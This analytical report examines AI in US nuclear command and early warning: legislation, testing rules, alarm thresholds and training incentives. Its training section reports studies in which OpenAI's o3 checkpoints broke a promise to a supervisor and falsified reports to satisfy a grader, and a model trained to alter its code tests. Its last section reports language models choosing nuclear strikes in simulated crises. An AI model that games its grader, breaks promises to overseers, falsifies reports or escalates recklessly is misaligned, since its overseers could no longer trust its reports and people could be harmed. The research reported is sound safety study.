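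The stakes of using AI in early warning are harder to judge. Participants in the 2025 meeting considered them low when simple software only combines streams of data. The false alarm of June 1980 is a reason to doubt this, because a faulty cheap chip and a badly chosen message format were enough to send crews to their bombers.

Lin says only that a use makes more sense the more of the six conditions it meets, and does not try to combine them into a score. Officials would need more than a count of conditions to approve or reject a purchase, because two proposals could each meet five, yet one might lack only a commercial equivalent while the other could start a war if it failed.

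### The human-control rule

In section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It said AI could do so by changing how weapon systems function, interfering with the validation of messages from command authorities, or weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

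The same section also encourages the use of AI. Congress wrote that AI could make communications and early-warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient and improve computer models of nuclear weapons, provided that it did not make strategic forces easier to compromise. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains no test, numerical limit, deadline or penalty.

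Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls section 1638 the country's first policy on AI in NC3. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the section. Two months after the act became law, the Federation of American Scientists found no guidance, even though a background paper for its meeting quoted the section. Section 1638 is a policy in that it states a goal, but it gives officials no method for deciding whether a particular system meets it.

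The rule also covers less than the Pentagon's earlier promise, made in 2022, to keep a human "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Section 1638 requires human action in executing the president's decision but does not mention the information the decision is based on. If software mistook a harmless event for an attack and the president ordered a launch as a result, the launch would satisfy the requirement as long as people carried it out.

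Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is technically in the loop, because the leader makes the decision, but the leader knows only what the system has supplied. People also tend to defer too much to computers, which is called automation bias. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least focus on what the person must do, though their meaning is also unsettled.

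### Writing the rule as a requirement

Parts of section 1638 could become testable requirements, most easily the part about validating messages. Suppose an AI tool helps crews check launch orders, and the buyer allows it to accept no more than one forged order in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers would need to try about 30,000 forgeries without a single acceptance to show that it meets this limit. That many trials would be impossible with human crews but practical with software.

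The buyer would also have to limit how often the tool rejected genuine orders, since a tool that rejected everything would never accept a forgery. Even with both limits, the requirement would cover only the kinds of forgery that the testers had thought of.

Engineers could check the rule on positive human action by examining the design. If the AI has no physical or digital path to the launch equipment, its output cannot launch a missile, however wrong it is. The stronger the separation, the less anyone needs to know about how the software behaves. Similar reasoning underlies the exclusion region in a modern warhead.

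Such a check would show that a person must act, but not that the person is using judgement. To test for judgement, a buyer could require that officers using the AI catch at least as many false warnings as officers without it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes experiments outside nuclear forces in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people monitoring a task with and without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse. They missed events that it had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

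The word "compromise" is also a difficulty because it implies a comparison with the safeguards before AI. To show that AI had not made an unauthorized launch more likely, officials would need to know how likely one was without it. They can't estimate that probability from a record with no unauthorized launches. A buyer would instead have to set limits for the individual safeguards and argue that together they were enough.

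### New limits before Congress

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act with more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Military AI and autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or shut them down, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

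The repository could supply the kind of error records that the warning system lacked before June 1980. But its value for NC3 would depend on whether nuclear commands had to report errors to it and whether anyone outside those commands could see the entries.

A ban on AI launch decisions is much clearer than section 1638, but it would prohibit something the Pentagon already says it will not do. It would not cover the stages before the decision, where AI is more likely to appear. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), would ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the draft does not do, and would class any use of AI relating to NC3 as "high-consequence". The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

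Small differences in wording could change what a proposal prohibits. A third proposal, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "to execute" a nuclear launch or detonation. Read literally, that might cover software that carries out a human order, such as a missile's guidance program if it used machine learning. The Senate committee's wording covers the decision but not the steps that follow it.

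None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that an attempt to bring the Senate committee's bill to the floor failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against.

The committee wanted the military both to adopt AI quickly and to test it more. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office tests many kinds of weapons, so the cut is not evidence of a decision about nuclear AI, but it would leave fewer people to find errors before a system enters service.

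### AI as a safeguard

Lin sees AI as a potential aid to safety as well as a danger. The Personnel Reliability Program requires the military to evaluate people continuously and sift through large amounts of information about them. AI could flag worrying items for a person to review. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, one of whom would misuse a weapon, screening wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. If AI cut that to 1 percent without making screening more likely to miss the dangerous person, reviewers would have about 100 cases to examine instead of 500.

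An AI system trained on commanders' past decisions might learn only which people they had removed. Nobody could easily confirm that the system was still catching dangerous people, because so few people have ever tried to misuse a nuclear weapon.

Lin's second example is easier to measure. AI could help keep unauthorized people away from weapons by recognizing authorized staff from patterns such as the way they walk. Testers could ask volunteers to impersonate authorized staff, then count how many got through and how often the system wrongly rejected the real staff. These tests would produce plenty of data on both kinds of error, making this safety measure an exception to the general claim that safety cannot be scored. A skilled intruder might still find a trick that no volunteer had tried.

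Better message checking could also serve both kinds of control. Participants in the 2025 meeting thought AI could help verify identities and signals, and might eventually help forces operate when communications were cut. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, also saw potential value in AI for secure communications. Such tools would reduce readiness failures if they recognized genuine orders through heavy interference, and safety failures if they detected forgeries. One product might do both, but the buyer would have to include both functions in the requirements.

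### Whether militaries will hold back

Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. A few analysts have come close to proposing it. The Federation of American Scientists cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's 2024 essay, "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever", as an example of pressure to rely more on automated systems, and even to delegate nuclear decisions to them. But the essay is not a military requirement, and the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep control.

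Horowitz gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and "militaries want their systems to work". A warning system that reported nonexistent attacks would not be useful. The American military has hesitated to adopt AI in critical systems partly because it might be unable to validate them fully. The United States also decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its new B-21 bomber. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said of the aircraft, "I like the man in the loop".

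This is good evidence that the military won't automate everything it can, but it is less reassuring about errors that rarely appear. Strategic Air Command also wanted its weapons to work, yet for years it kept older designs on alert that might not have been safe in a fuel fire.

Horowitz describes three stages in how people respond to a new technology. At first they expect too much of it, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. Then, often after accidents or disappointments, they trust it less than it deserves. Finally, with experience, their expectations match its performance. If AI could expose false alarms sooner, a military that trusted it too little to use it would be running an unnecessary risk. But Horowitz also suggests that a little excess doubt about a missile-warning system could help protect against automation bias.

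Whether a nuclear force would ever reach the third stage depends on what it can learn from experience. Suppose a warning system gives a convincing false warning of attack once every 20 years on average. It would have about a 60 percent chance of giving none in its first ten years. During those years, its users would see every day how fast it was and how well it tracked test launches. They would come to judge its speed accurately but could overestimate its safety. Horowitz recommends training people in what algorithms can and cannot do, which could help. Training could also include deliberate false warnings, so that users would see the system fail before it mattered.

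Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear systems may reflect a sense that its conventional forces are weak, and countries with vulnerable arsenals, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. If so, the countries most afraid of a readiness failure would accept the greatest risk of a safety failure. They might do so knowingly, as Wohlstetter did when he recommended greater alertness. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is not yet sufficient to test these predictions.

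### Requirements and motives

In these documents, American officials and lawmakers name benefits that an organization could measure, but they state limits too vaguely to measure. This does not show that they care more about readiness than safety. Speed and efficiency are easier to put into words than a permitted rate of false warnings, which few politicians would want to defend in public. Officials may also have set such rates in secret.

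To show that a lack of safety data shaped a purchase, a researcher would need the drafts of the requirement and the reasons for each change. Good evidence would be a record that officials considered a limit on wrongful action and dropped it because nobody could measure it.

One change of wording in the House subcommittee's proposals is hard to interpret without those reasons. Current law requires a regular report to Congress on nuclear forces, including plans to "enhance the safety, security, and reliability" of part of them. The subcommittee would replace those words with "sustain and modernize". The change would remove "reliability" as well as "safety", so it isn't clear evidence of a loss of interest in safety in particular.

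## What tests of nuclear AI systems can show

Once a buyer sets a limit on wrongful action, someone has to check that the system meets it. The Pentagon has rules for testing military AI, and the Air Force has much stricter ones for the software that arms and launches its nuclear weapons. An AI system that assesses warnings or advises commanders could be covered by the Pentagon's rules but not the Air Force's.

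### Testing before and after fielding

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage for AI. In operational testing, a service's own test agency checks whether the people who will use the system can do their jobs with it under realistic conditions. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may not match performance in operations.

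The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024, sets the rules for operational testing. Developers use some data to train and tune a model, and share another set with the testers. The testers also keep a set that the developers never see. This withheld set must reflect realistic operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include situations unlike those in the training data.

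Withholding this set matters because developers who keep adjusting a model to do well in one setting can make it worse in others. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon whose developers trained its AI on many landscapes but validated it only in temperate Europe. The weapon might do badly in the tropics, and the failure could be hard to detect.

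Testers must also evaluate how often a system performs tasks that nobody intended and what its errors could cause. Testing continues after the system enters service. The manual therefore requires the Pentagon to measure wrongful action, but it does not apply to generative AI, the kind used in chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Pentagon intends to add them when methods for testing them mature.

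Several officials share approval authority. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental test strategy for some of the largest programmes and advises on others. The director of operational testing approves exceptions to the manual for programmes on an oversight list. An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a programme moves to its next stage.

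### The Air Force's criteria for nuclear software

Software that handles the signals for arming or launching an Air Force nuclear weapon needs a separate safety certification. The criteria are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), known as manual 91-119 and last revised in August 2022. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a 2025 conference where more than 80 experts worked on a new version. The Air Force expected to publish it that year, but no new version was public by early December 2026.

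Reviewers of the most sensitive software must verify that it performs authorized functions when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". They also look for sabotage. They cannot belong to the same company or government organization as the developers. They may not share their test methods with the developers, and their fault reports should not reveal which test found the problem. A reviewer must wait at least three years before joining the developers' team.

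The manual reverses how missile silos are scored, where a fault counts as a failure if it would prevent a launch. If an operator tries to arm a weapon and the signal does not get through, the Department of the Air Force generally treats this as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. It becomes a safety problem if the operator withdraws the command and the software fails to cancel it. How fast the software passes on an arming or launch signal "is not a safety concern".

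These rules are good evidence against the claim that military organizations measure only readiness. The Air Force rigorously checks part of its nuclear equipment for wrongful action, even though no unauthorized launch has ever occurred.

Manual 91-119 never mentions AI or machine learning, but a neural network would have trouble meeting several of its requirements. The manual requires source code that reviewers can understand and audit. The code that runs a network may be short and readable, but the network's behaviour also depends on a huge number of parameters, numerical values set during training that nobody can read as instructions. The manual's definition of software includes data files and external parameters that affect a weapon's operation, so it probably covers the network's parameters. The manual also forbids software from changing its own instructions, which would probably rule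 out a model that keeps learning in service. A programme office could still request a deviation from any of these rules.

The larger gap is that the criteria apply mainly to software that processes data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorize or monitor the use of a weapon. Early warning is not on that list. Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt because the operator who enters the targeting data into the weapon system supplies the human intent. An AI system could therefore contribute to a false warning or a bad plan without needing this certification. Other rules, some of them classified, may cover such systems.

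### Two ways to test one decision aid

Suppose a command post wants a program that reads warning data and incoming orders and recommends whether to act on them. If testers present only simulated attacks and valid orders, and score the program on how often and how quickly it recommends action, one that always recommends acting at once would get a perfect score.

A broader test would add forged and expired orders, corrupted data, realistic exercises and long quiet periods. Testers would also count how often the aid recommended action when it should not have. Here are invented results for two competing products.

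| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and valid orders recognized | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Average time to a recommendation | 20 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Wrongful recommendations in the added trials | 60 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

A buyer who saw only the top two rows would choose Product A.

For Product B, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of wrongful recommendations at 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. But this limit applies only to situations like those in the test, mixed in the same proportions. If only 100 of the 3,000 trials were exercises, the limit for exercises alone would be about 3 percent. And if testers had made all 3,000 trials by slightly varying 30 basic scenarios, the trials might provide little more evidence than 30 would, which would put the limit at nearly 10 percent.

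How much a 0.1 percent error rate matters also depends on how often the aid makes a decision. At that rate, an aid that assessed incoming data once a minute would make about 526 wrongful recommendations a year. Testers can set a much tighter limit on the error rate for quiet periods by replaying old sensor recordings. Ten years of recordings without a wrongful recommendation would lower the limit to about one every three years. But the recordings include only the kinds of interference and malfunction that have already happened.

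### What an AI system cannot learn from sensors

More trials cannot remove the problem that Lin sees in the November 1979 test scenario. Software that receives only sensor data cannot distinguish a perfect simulation from a real attack, so an aid that recognized 99 percent of real attacks would also raise the alarm in 99 percent of perfect simulations. Retraining it to ignore such simulations would make it miss the real attacks they resemble.

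Training could make the confusion more likely. No country has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to use simulations to teach an AI system what one looks like. A scenario like the one in 1979 could closely resemble the system's training examples of an attack.

Lin concludes that recognizing the 1979 warning as false required someone who could look beyond the sensor data. A test of an AI system should therefore include outside information, such as whether anyone is running an exercise or testing equipment, and what intelligence agencies know about the other side's forces. Testers could then see whether the system uses this information.

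In some trials, the outside information should be misleading. An aid might learn to dismiss any warning that arrives during an exercise, and an enemy who knew the schedule could attack then. The aid might also give too much weight to political calm, which could precede a surprise attack. If every test warning during an exercise or a calm period were false, testers would reward both mistakes.

### When the model changes

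Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. Retraining a network to fix one error can change its responses in unrelated situations. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its test manual that repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model.

Testers can run the same 3,000 trials on the new version. If it passes them all and the developers did not use those trials to guide the update, the 0.1 percent limit applies again. If the developers did use them, the model may have learned the answers, and testers would need new trials. Software can run thousands of trials overnight, but trials with officers would take much longer.

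Under Manual 91-119, the Air Force may field only the exact software configuration that it has certified, and moving the software to a different processor can require a new review. Programme offices cannot apply rapid, commercial-style updates to software that could affect arming or launch signals. They may apply them to other software if it cannot send data to the critical software.

An advisory AI system on the other side of that barrier could change often, even though its advice might influence the people who give the orders. Freezing the model would keep the test evidence valid but delay repairs to newly discovered security flaws.

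### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can sometimes give assurance that no number of trials could. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the system and an exact requirement, then prove that the model always meets the requirement (Andrew Fishberg, in Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, *On the Horizon*, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025).

For a warning network *f*, the requirement might concern a set of sensor readings *x* that the network correctly classifies as "no attack":

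f(x′) = "no attack" for every x′ within 1 percent of x

A proof of this would cover every error of up to 1 percent in the readings, including combinations of errors that no tester would think to try. But it would apply only to the chosen readings *x*, so engineers would have to repeat it for other readings or prove a result that covers a whole range of them.

Such proofs become much harder as networks grow. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's networks each had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Later tools have worked on networks with millions of parameters, but mostly to prove that tiny changes to a particular input would not alter the output. Even those networks are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, which have billions of parameters.

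Fishberg thinks AI that looks for patterns in numerical sensor data can have strong guarantees, although the research is still at an early stage. He is more doubtful about AI that summarizes intelligence or recommends strategy, because nobody can define exactly what counts as a fair summary or good advice.

A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. Fishberg compares it to an engineer's proof that a bridge design will carry a certain load. The bridge may still fail if the steel is weaker than the engineer assumed or salt water corrodes the foundations. Similarly, a warning network that met the 1 percent requirement could still have classified the 1979 simulation as real. The proof covers how the network responds to its inputs, but not where those inputs came from or what officers do with the result.

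Proofs can reduce the work needed to make some changes. Fishberg writes that engineers who replace a sensor need to show only that the new one meets the assumptions in the existing proof. A retrained network would need a new proof.

Engineers can also reduce how much they have to prove about complicated software. The Department of the Air Force suggests adding a small device that monitors a regular signal from the main processor and deactivates the weapon's critical functions if the signal stops. Engineers can check this device much more thoroughly than the processor because it is so simple. The device works because the safe response to a broken processor is known in advance. Early-warning systems have no equally simple safe response, since switching off the alarm could mean missing an attack.

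### Officers and software together

Experiments that Horowitz describes suggest that even a thoroughly tested aid can make its users worse at their jobs. The Pentagon's test manual therefore requires testers to evaluate people and AI as a team, which includes measuring operators' mental and physical responses.

Suppose an aid accepts 1 percent of false warnings as real, and officers working alone would accept 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.05 percent of false warnings. But if officers followed the aid 80 percent of the time when it was wrong, both would accept 0.8 percent of false warnings, 16 times as many.

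Testers could measure that 80 percent figure by collecting false warnings that fool the aid and presenting them to officers who are using it. This would take far fewer trials than waiting for the aid to make mistakes at random. The trials would still have to resemble ordinary duty, because officers who saw a false warning every few minutes would soon expect the next one. Fishberg cites crashes of self-driving cars and misfires of Patriot missiles as evidence that people struggle to stay vigilant when a machine rarely fails. If testers hid one false warning in each eight-hour shift, 300 trials would take 2,400 hours of duty.

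### Who would pay for the trials

The Pentagon's operational test office could press the services to run trials like these, but it has lost about half its staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts in May 2025 in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He said the reorganization would improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" and called some of the office's functions redundant. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, the memo also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

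The office later regained some of the posts, as the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show.

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |

The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop.

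Former officials said the staff cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The services still carry out the tests themselves. But GAO found that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" because of the cuts, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon had scrapped its public reports on weapons testing by the end of August 2026. This will also make it harder for the public to judge the effects of the cuts.

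The memo's appeal to readiness is only weak evidence that officials put readiness ahead of safety. The office mostly examines whether weapons work in combat, so the cuts also reduce what the Pentagon can learn about readiness.

Secrecy adds a difficulty for nuclear systems. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace to do so.

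Much of the responsibility for testing for wrongful action would therefore fall on the services. The programme office buying an aid would normally have to pay for the trials, and the service's operational test agency would run them. Strategic Command and NORAD could supply realistic orders and warning data. But a programme manager under pressure to deliver on time has little reason to fund thousands of extra trials that could only delay the product.

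The Air Force partly addresses this problem for critical nuclear software by requiring reviewers to be financially independent of the developers. The programme office still chooses the reviewers, with the Safety Center's approval. Congress could extend that independence to warning and decision aids by giving an outside test office its own budget for trials in which the right response is to do nothing.

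## What training rewards in a nuclear AI system

An outside test office could reject a bad warning aid, but only after developers had trained it. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve a score, so whatever an organization counts can become the model's objective. An officer whose commander rewards only readiness may still look after safety out of pride in the job. A model has only whatever comparable tendencies its earlier training left in it.

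What an organization measures can affect training at four points. Developers choose the training examples, decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error, and set the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. They may also train it on ratings from its users. A preference for readiness can enter at any of these points without anyone deciding that false alarms don't matter.

### How strong the evidence must be

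Suppose a program examines each event that the sensors detect and either raises an alarm or does nothing. To keep the average cost of its mistakes as low as possible, it should raise the alarm when:

likelihood ratio > (cost of false alarm × probability of no attack) / (cost of miss × probability of attack)

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more likely the sensor readings are during an attack than without one. The probabilities on the right apply before anyone looks at the readings.

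The rule comes from comparing the expected harm of doing nothing with the expected harm of raising an alarm. The first is the harm of a miss times the probability, given the readings, that the event is an attack. The second is the harm of a false alarm times the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this comparison into the one above.

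Suppose one event in a million is an attack, and a system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises the alarm for 1 percent of harmless events. In 100 million events, it would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about a million false alarms, so about one alarm in 10,000 would be for a real attack. Officers might learn to ignore the alarms, as Harold Brown feared after the false alarms of 1980.

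An alarm from this system is 99 times as likely during an attack as without one (a likelihood ratio of 99). If two such systems used independent sensors and both raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be only about 1 percent. With three systems it would be about 50 percent, and with four it would be 99 percent. But if a test scenario reached all four systems, their errors would no longer be independent and these figures would not hold.

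### The balance of the training data

Developers often train a model on roughly equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks so that it learns to recognize both. If the numbers are equal and the two mistakes are equally bad, the rule gives a threshold of 1. The model then learns to raise the alarm whenever the readings are even slightly more likely in an attack than without one. If only one in a million events in the field is an attack, the threshold should be about a million.

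| Share of events that are attacks | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Equal | 1 |
| One in a million | Equal | About 1,000,000 |
| One in a million | 1,000 times as high | About 1,000 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 times as high | About 1 |

The first and last rows have almost the same threshold, so using the balanced model in the field without correction would have almost the same effect as deciding that a missed attack is a million times worse than a false alarm. Some officials might accept that ratio, but they should know they are choosing it.

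Raw field data creates the opposite danger, a system that misses attacks. If one event in a million is an attack, a model that never warns is 99.9999 percent accurate. The detector in the earlier example is only 99 percent accurate because it raises so many false alarms. Training that rewarded accuracy alone would therefore favour the model that never warns. An organization's choice of training data and scoring method can bias a system toward either false alarms or missed attacks.

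Developers cannot get the right balance of attacks and harmless events from real records, because they have to simulate the attacks and choose how many to include. They can correct for that choice after training if the model's probabilities are accurate for the training mix. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events reports a 99.99 percent chance of attack, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9,999. If only one event in a million is an attack, the corrected chance is about 1 percent.

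The harder problem is that nobody knows the true probability of attack, and it changes. If it rose to one in 1,000 during a crisis, the threshold would fall from a million to about 1,000, so the system would raise the alarm on much weaker evidence. But a false alarm could also do far more harm in a crisis. If that harm rose a thousandfold too, the threshold would stay at about a million.

The harm an alarm can do also depends on the response it triggers. Asking an officer to check another sensor takes a few seconds, whereas sending crews to their bombers could frighten the other side. A command post could use a low threshold for checking another sensor and much higher ones for alerting forces or calling the president.

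### Ratings from exercises

Chatbot developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A military could train a decision aid the same way, with ratings from officers who use it in exercises.

Suppose officers give confident advice 5 points if it proves right and 1 point if it proves wrong, and always give 3.5 points to advice to check further. If 95 percent of the exercises contain an attack that is real within the scenario, an aid that always confidently reports an attack will average 4.8 points, so training would favour it over an aid that always advises checking further. The cautious aid would score higher only if fewer than 62.5 percent of the exercises contained an attack, whereas on ordinary duty almost no events are attacks.

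Ratings could also reward speed. Officers working against a time limit might prefer an aid that answers at once, and a mistaken launch in an exercise harms no one. If officers rate the advice before learning whether it was right, a confident tone might raise the rating even when the advice is wrong.

This effect is possible, but there is no public evidence that any military trains nuclear aids on such ratings. Raters could also push a model toward restraint if they valued doubt and diplomacy. The result depends on who the raters are, what happens in their exercises and what they know when they rate the model.

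### When the score becomes the target

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites software that seemed to recognize pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Similarly, if all of a warning system's examples of attacks came from a simulator and all its harmless events came from real sensors, it might learn to recognize the simulator. It would do well in training, but it could mistake a test scenario for an attack and miss a real one. Developers could reduce this risk by simulating harmless events as well.

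A model can also learn to aim at satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this "reward-seeking". It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which a grader rewarded finishing tasks while company leaders wanted honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, so they gave the copies no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

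In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents favoured finishing tasks | Broke the promise when the documents favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The column headings refer to the grader's preferences, and the company's leaders wanted the opposite in each case. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

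They also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, company leaders or the law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed little during training. This suggests that the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

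Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the effect. Another group, Redwood Research, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that could earn rewards by altering the tests for its code. On one question of coding style, reversing the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86.

The evidence has important limits. The increase during training appeared in one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and was weak or uncertain in some tests. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively, and training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the product OpenAI released.

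The results also apply more naturally to language models than to a small program that classifies radar signals, which may have no representation of a grader. They suggest a way to check whether good test results would last for a language model that advised officers. Testers could train copies of the model on opposite accounts of what examiners reward, then see whether the advice changed. If the copy trained on the account that examiners value speed became more likely to recommend a launch, the original model's caution in earlier tests would be poor evidence of its behavior in service.

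### Language models in simulated crises

Several studies have put commercial language models into invented nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play rival national leaders. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models for a single decision at the end of a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about what a country should do.

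| Type of test | Models | Amount of testing | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games between rival leaders | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of a strategic strike in 76% |
| Single decisions | Nine, from six companies | About 30 runs per model in each of 12 conditions | Five models launched in at least 68% of runs in every condition |
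| Multiple choice | Eight American and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of crisis answers, with use under 2% |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games had an average of about 31 decisions each, and a game counted as nuclear if it included even one nuclear strike. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 percent of its decisions and those decisions were independent, about 47 percent of games of that length would include nuclear use. That is still far below 95 percent, so the scenarios, instructions and models probably mattered too.

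The goals that researchers gave the models may have mattered most. In Touchent's test, launching always guaranteed a win, the enemy could not retaliate, and the model was told that its leaders expected to win. The instructions did not mention civilian deaths. A high launch rate under these conditions mostly shows what a model does when its stated objective has no penalty for launching. Even so, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run in which its side was already certain to win without launching.

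League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the goal more directly. They ran games between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so this is a promising hypothesis rather than a firm result. It fits the idea that an organization's definition of success can shape a system's advice.

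Deadlines had a similar effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

Payne suggests that human ratings had taught GPT-5.2 its restraint, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame it. This is a guess that cannot be checked without OpenAI's training records. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training data instead. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while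 officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would learn mostly from the threats. Panda and Reddie did not test this explanation, but it shows how the choice of training data could matter even if nobody rewarded aggression.

The models' restraint also varied with the language used and from one run to the next. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of Touchent's runs in English but only 17 percent in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of these questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others. Two officers who asked the same question could get very different advice. The researchers did not collect answers from human experts, so it is unclear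 whether people would have been more consistent.

These studies test general-purpose models rather than fielded nuclear systems. A military system would have its own instructions, data and human reviewers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such scenarios are unrealistic because leaders would not hand over nuclear decisions or blindly follow an AI's advice. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but says militaries already use such models to advise human strategists.

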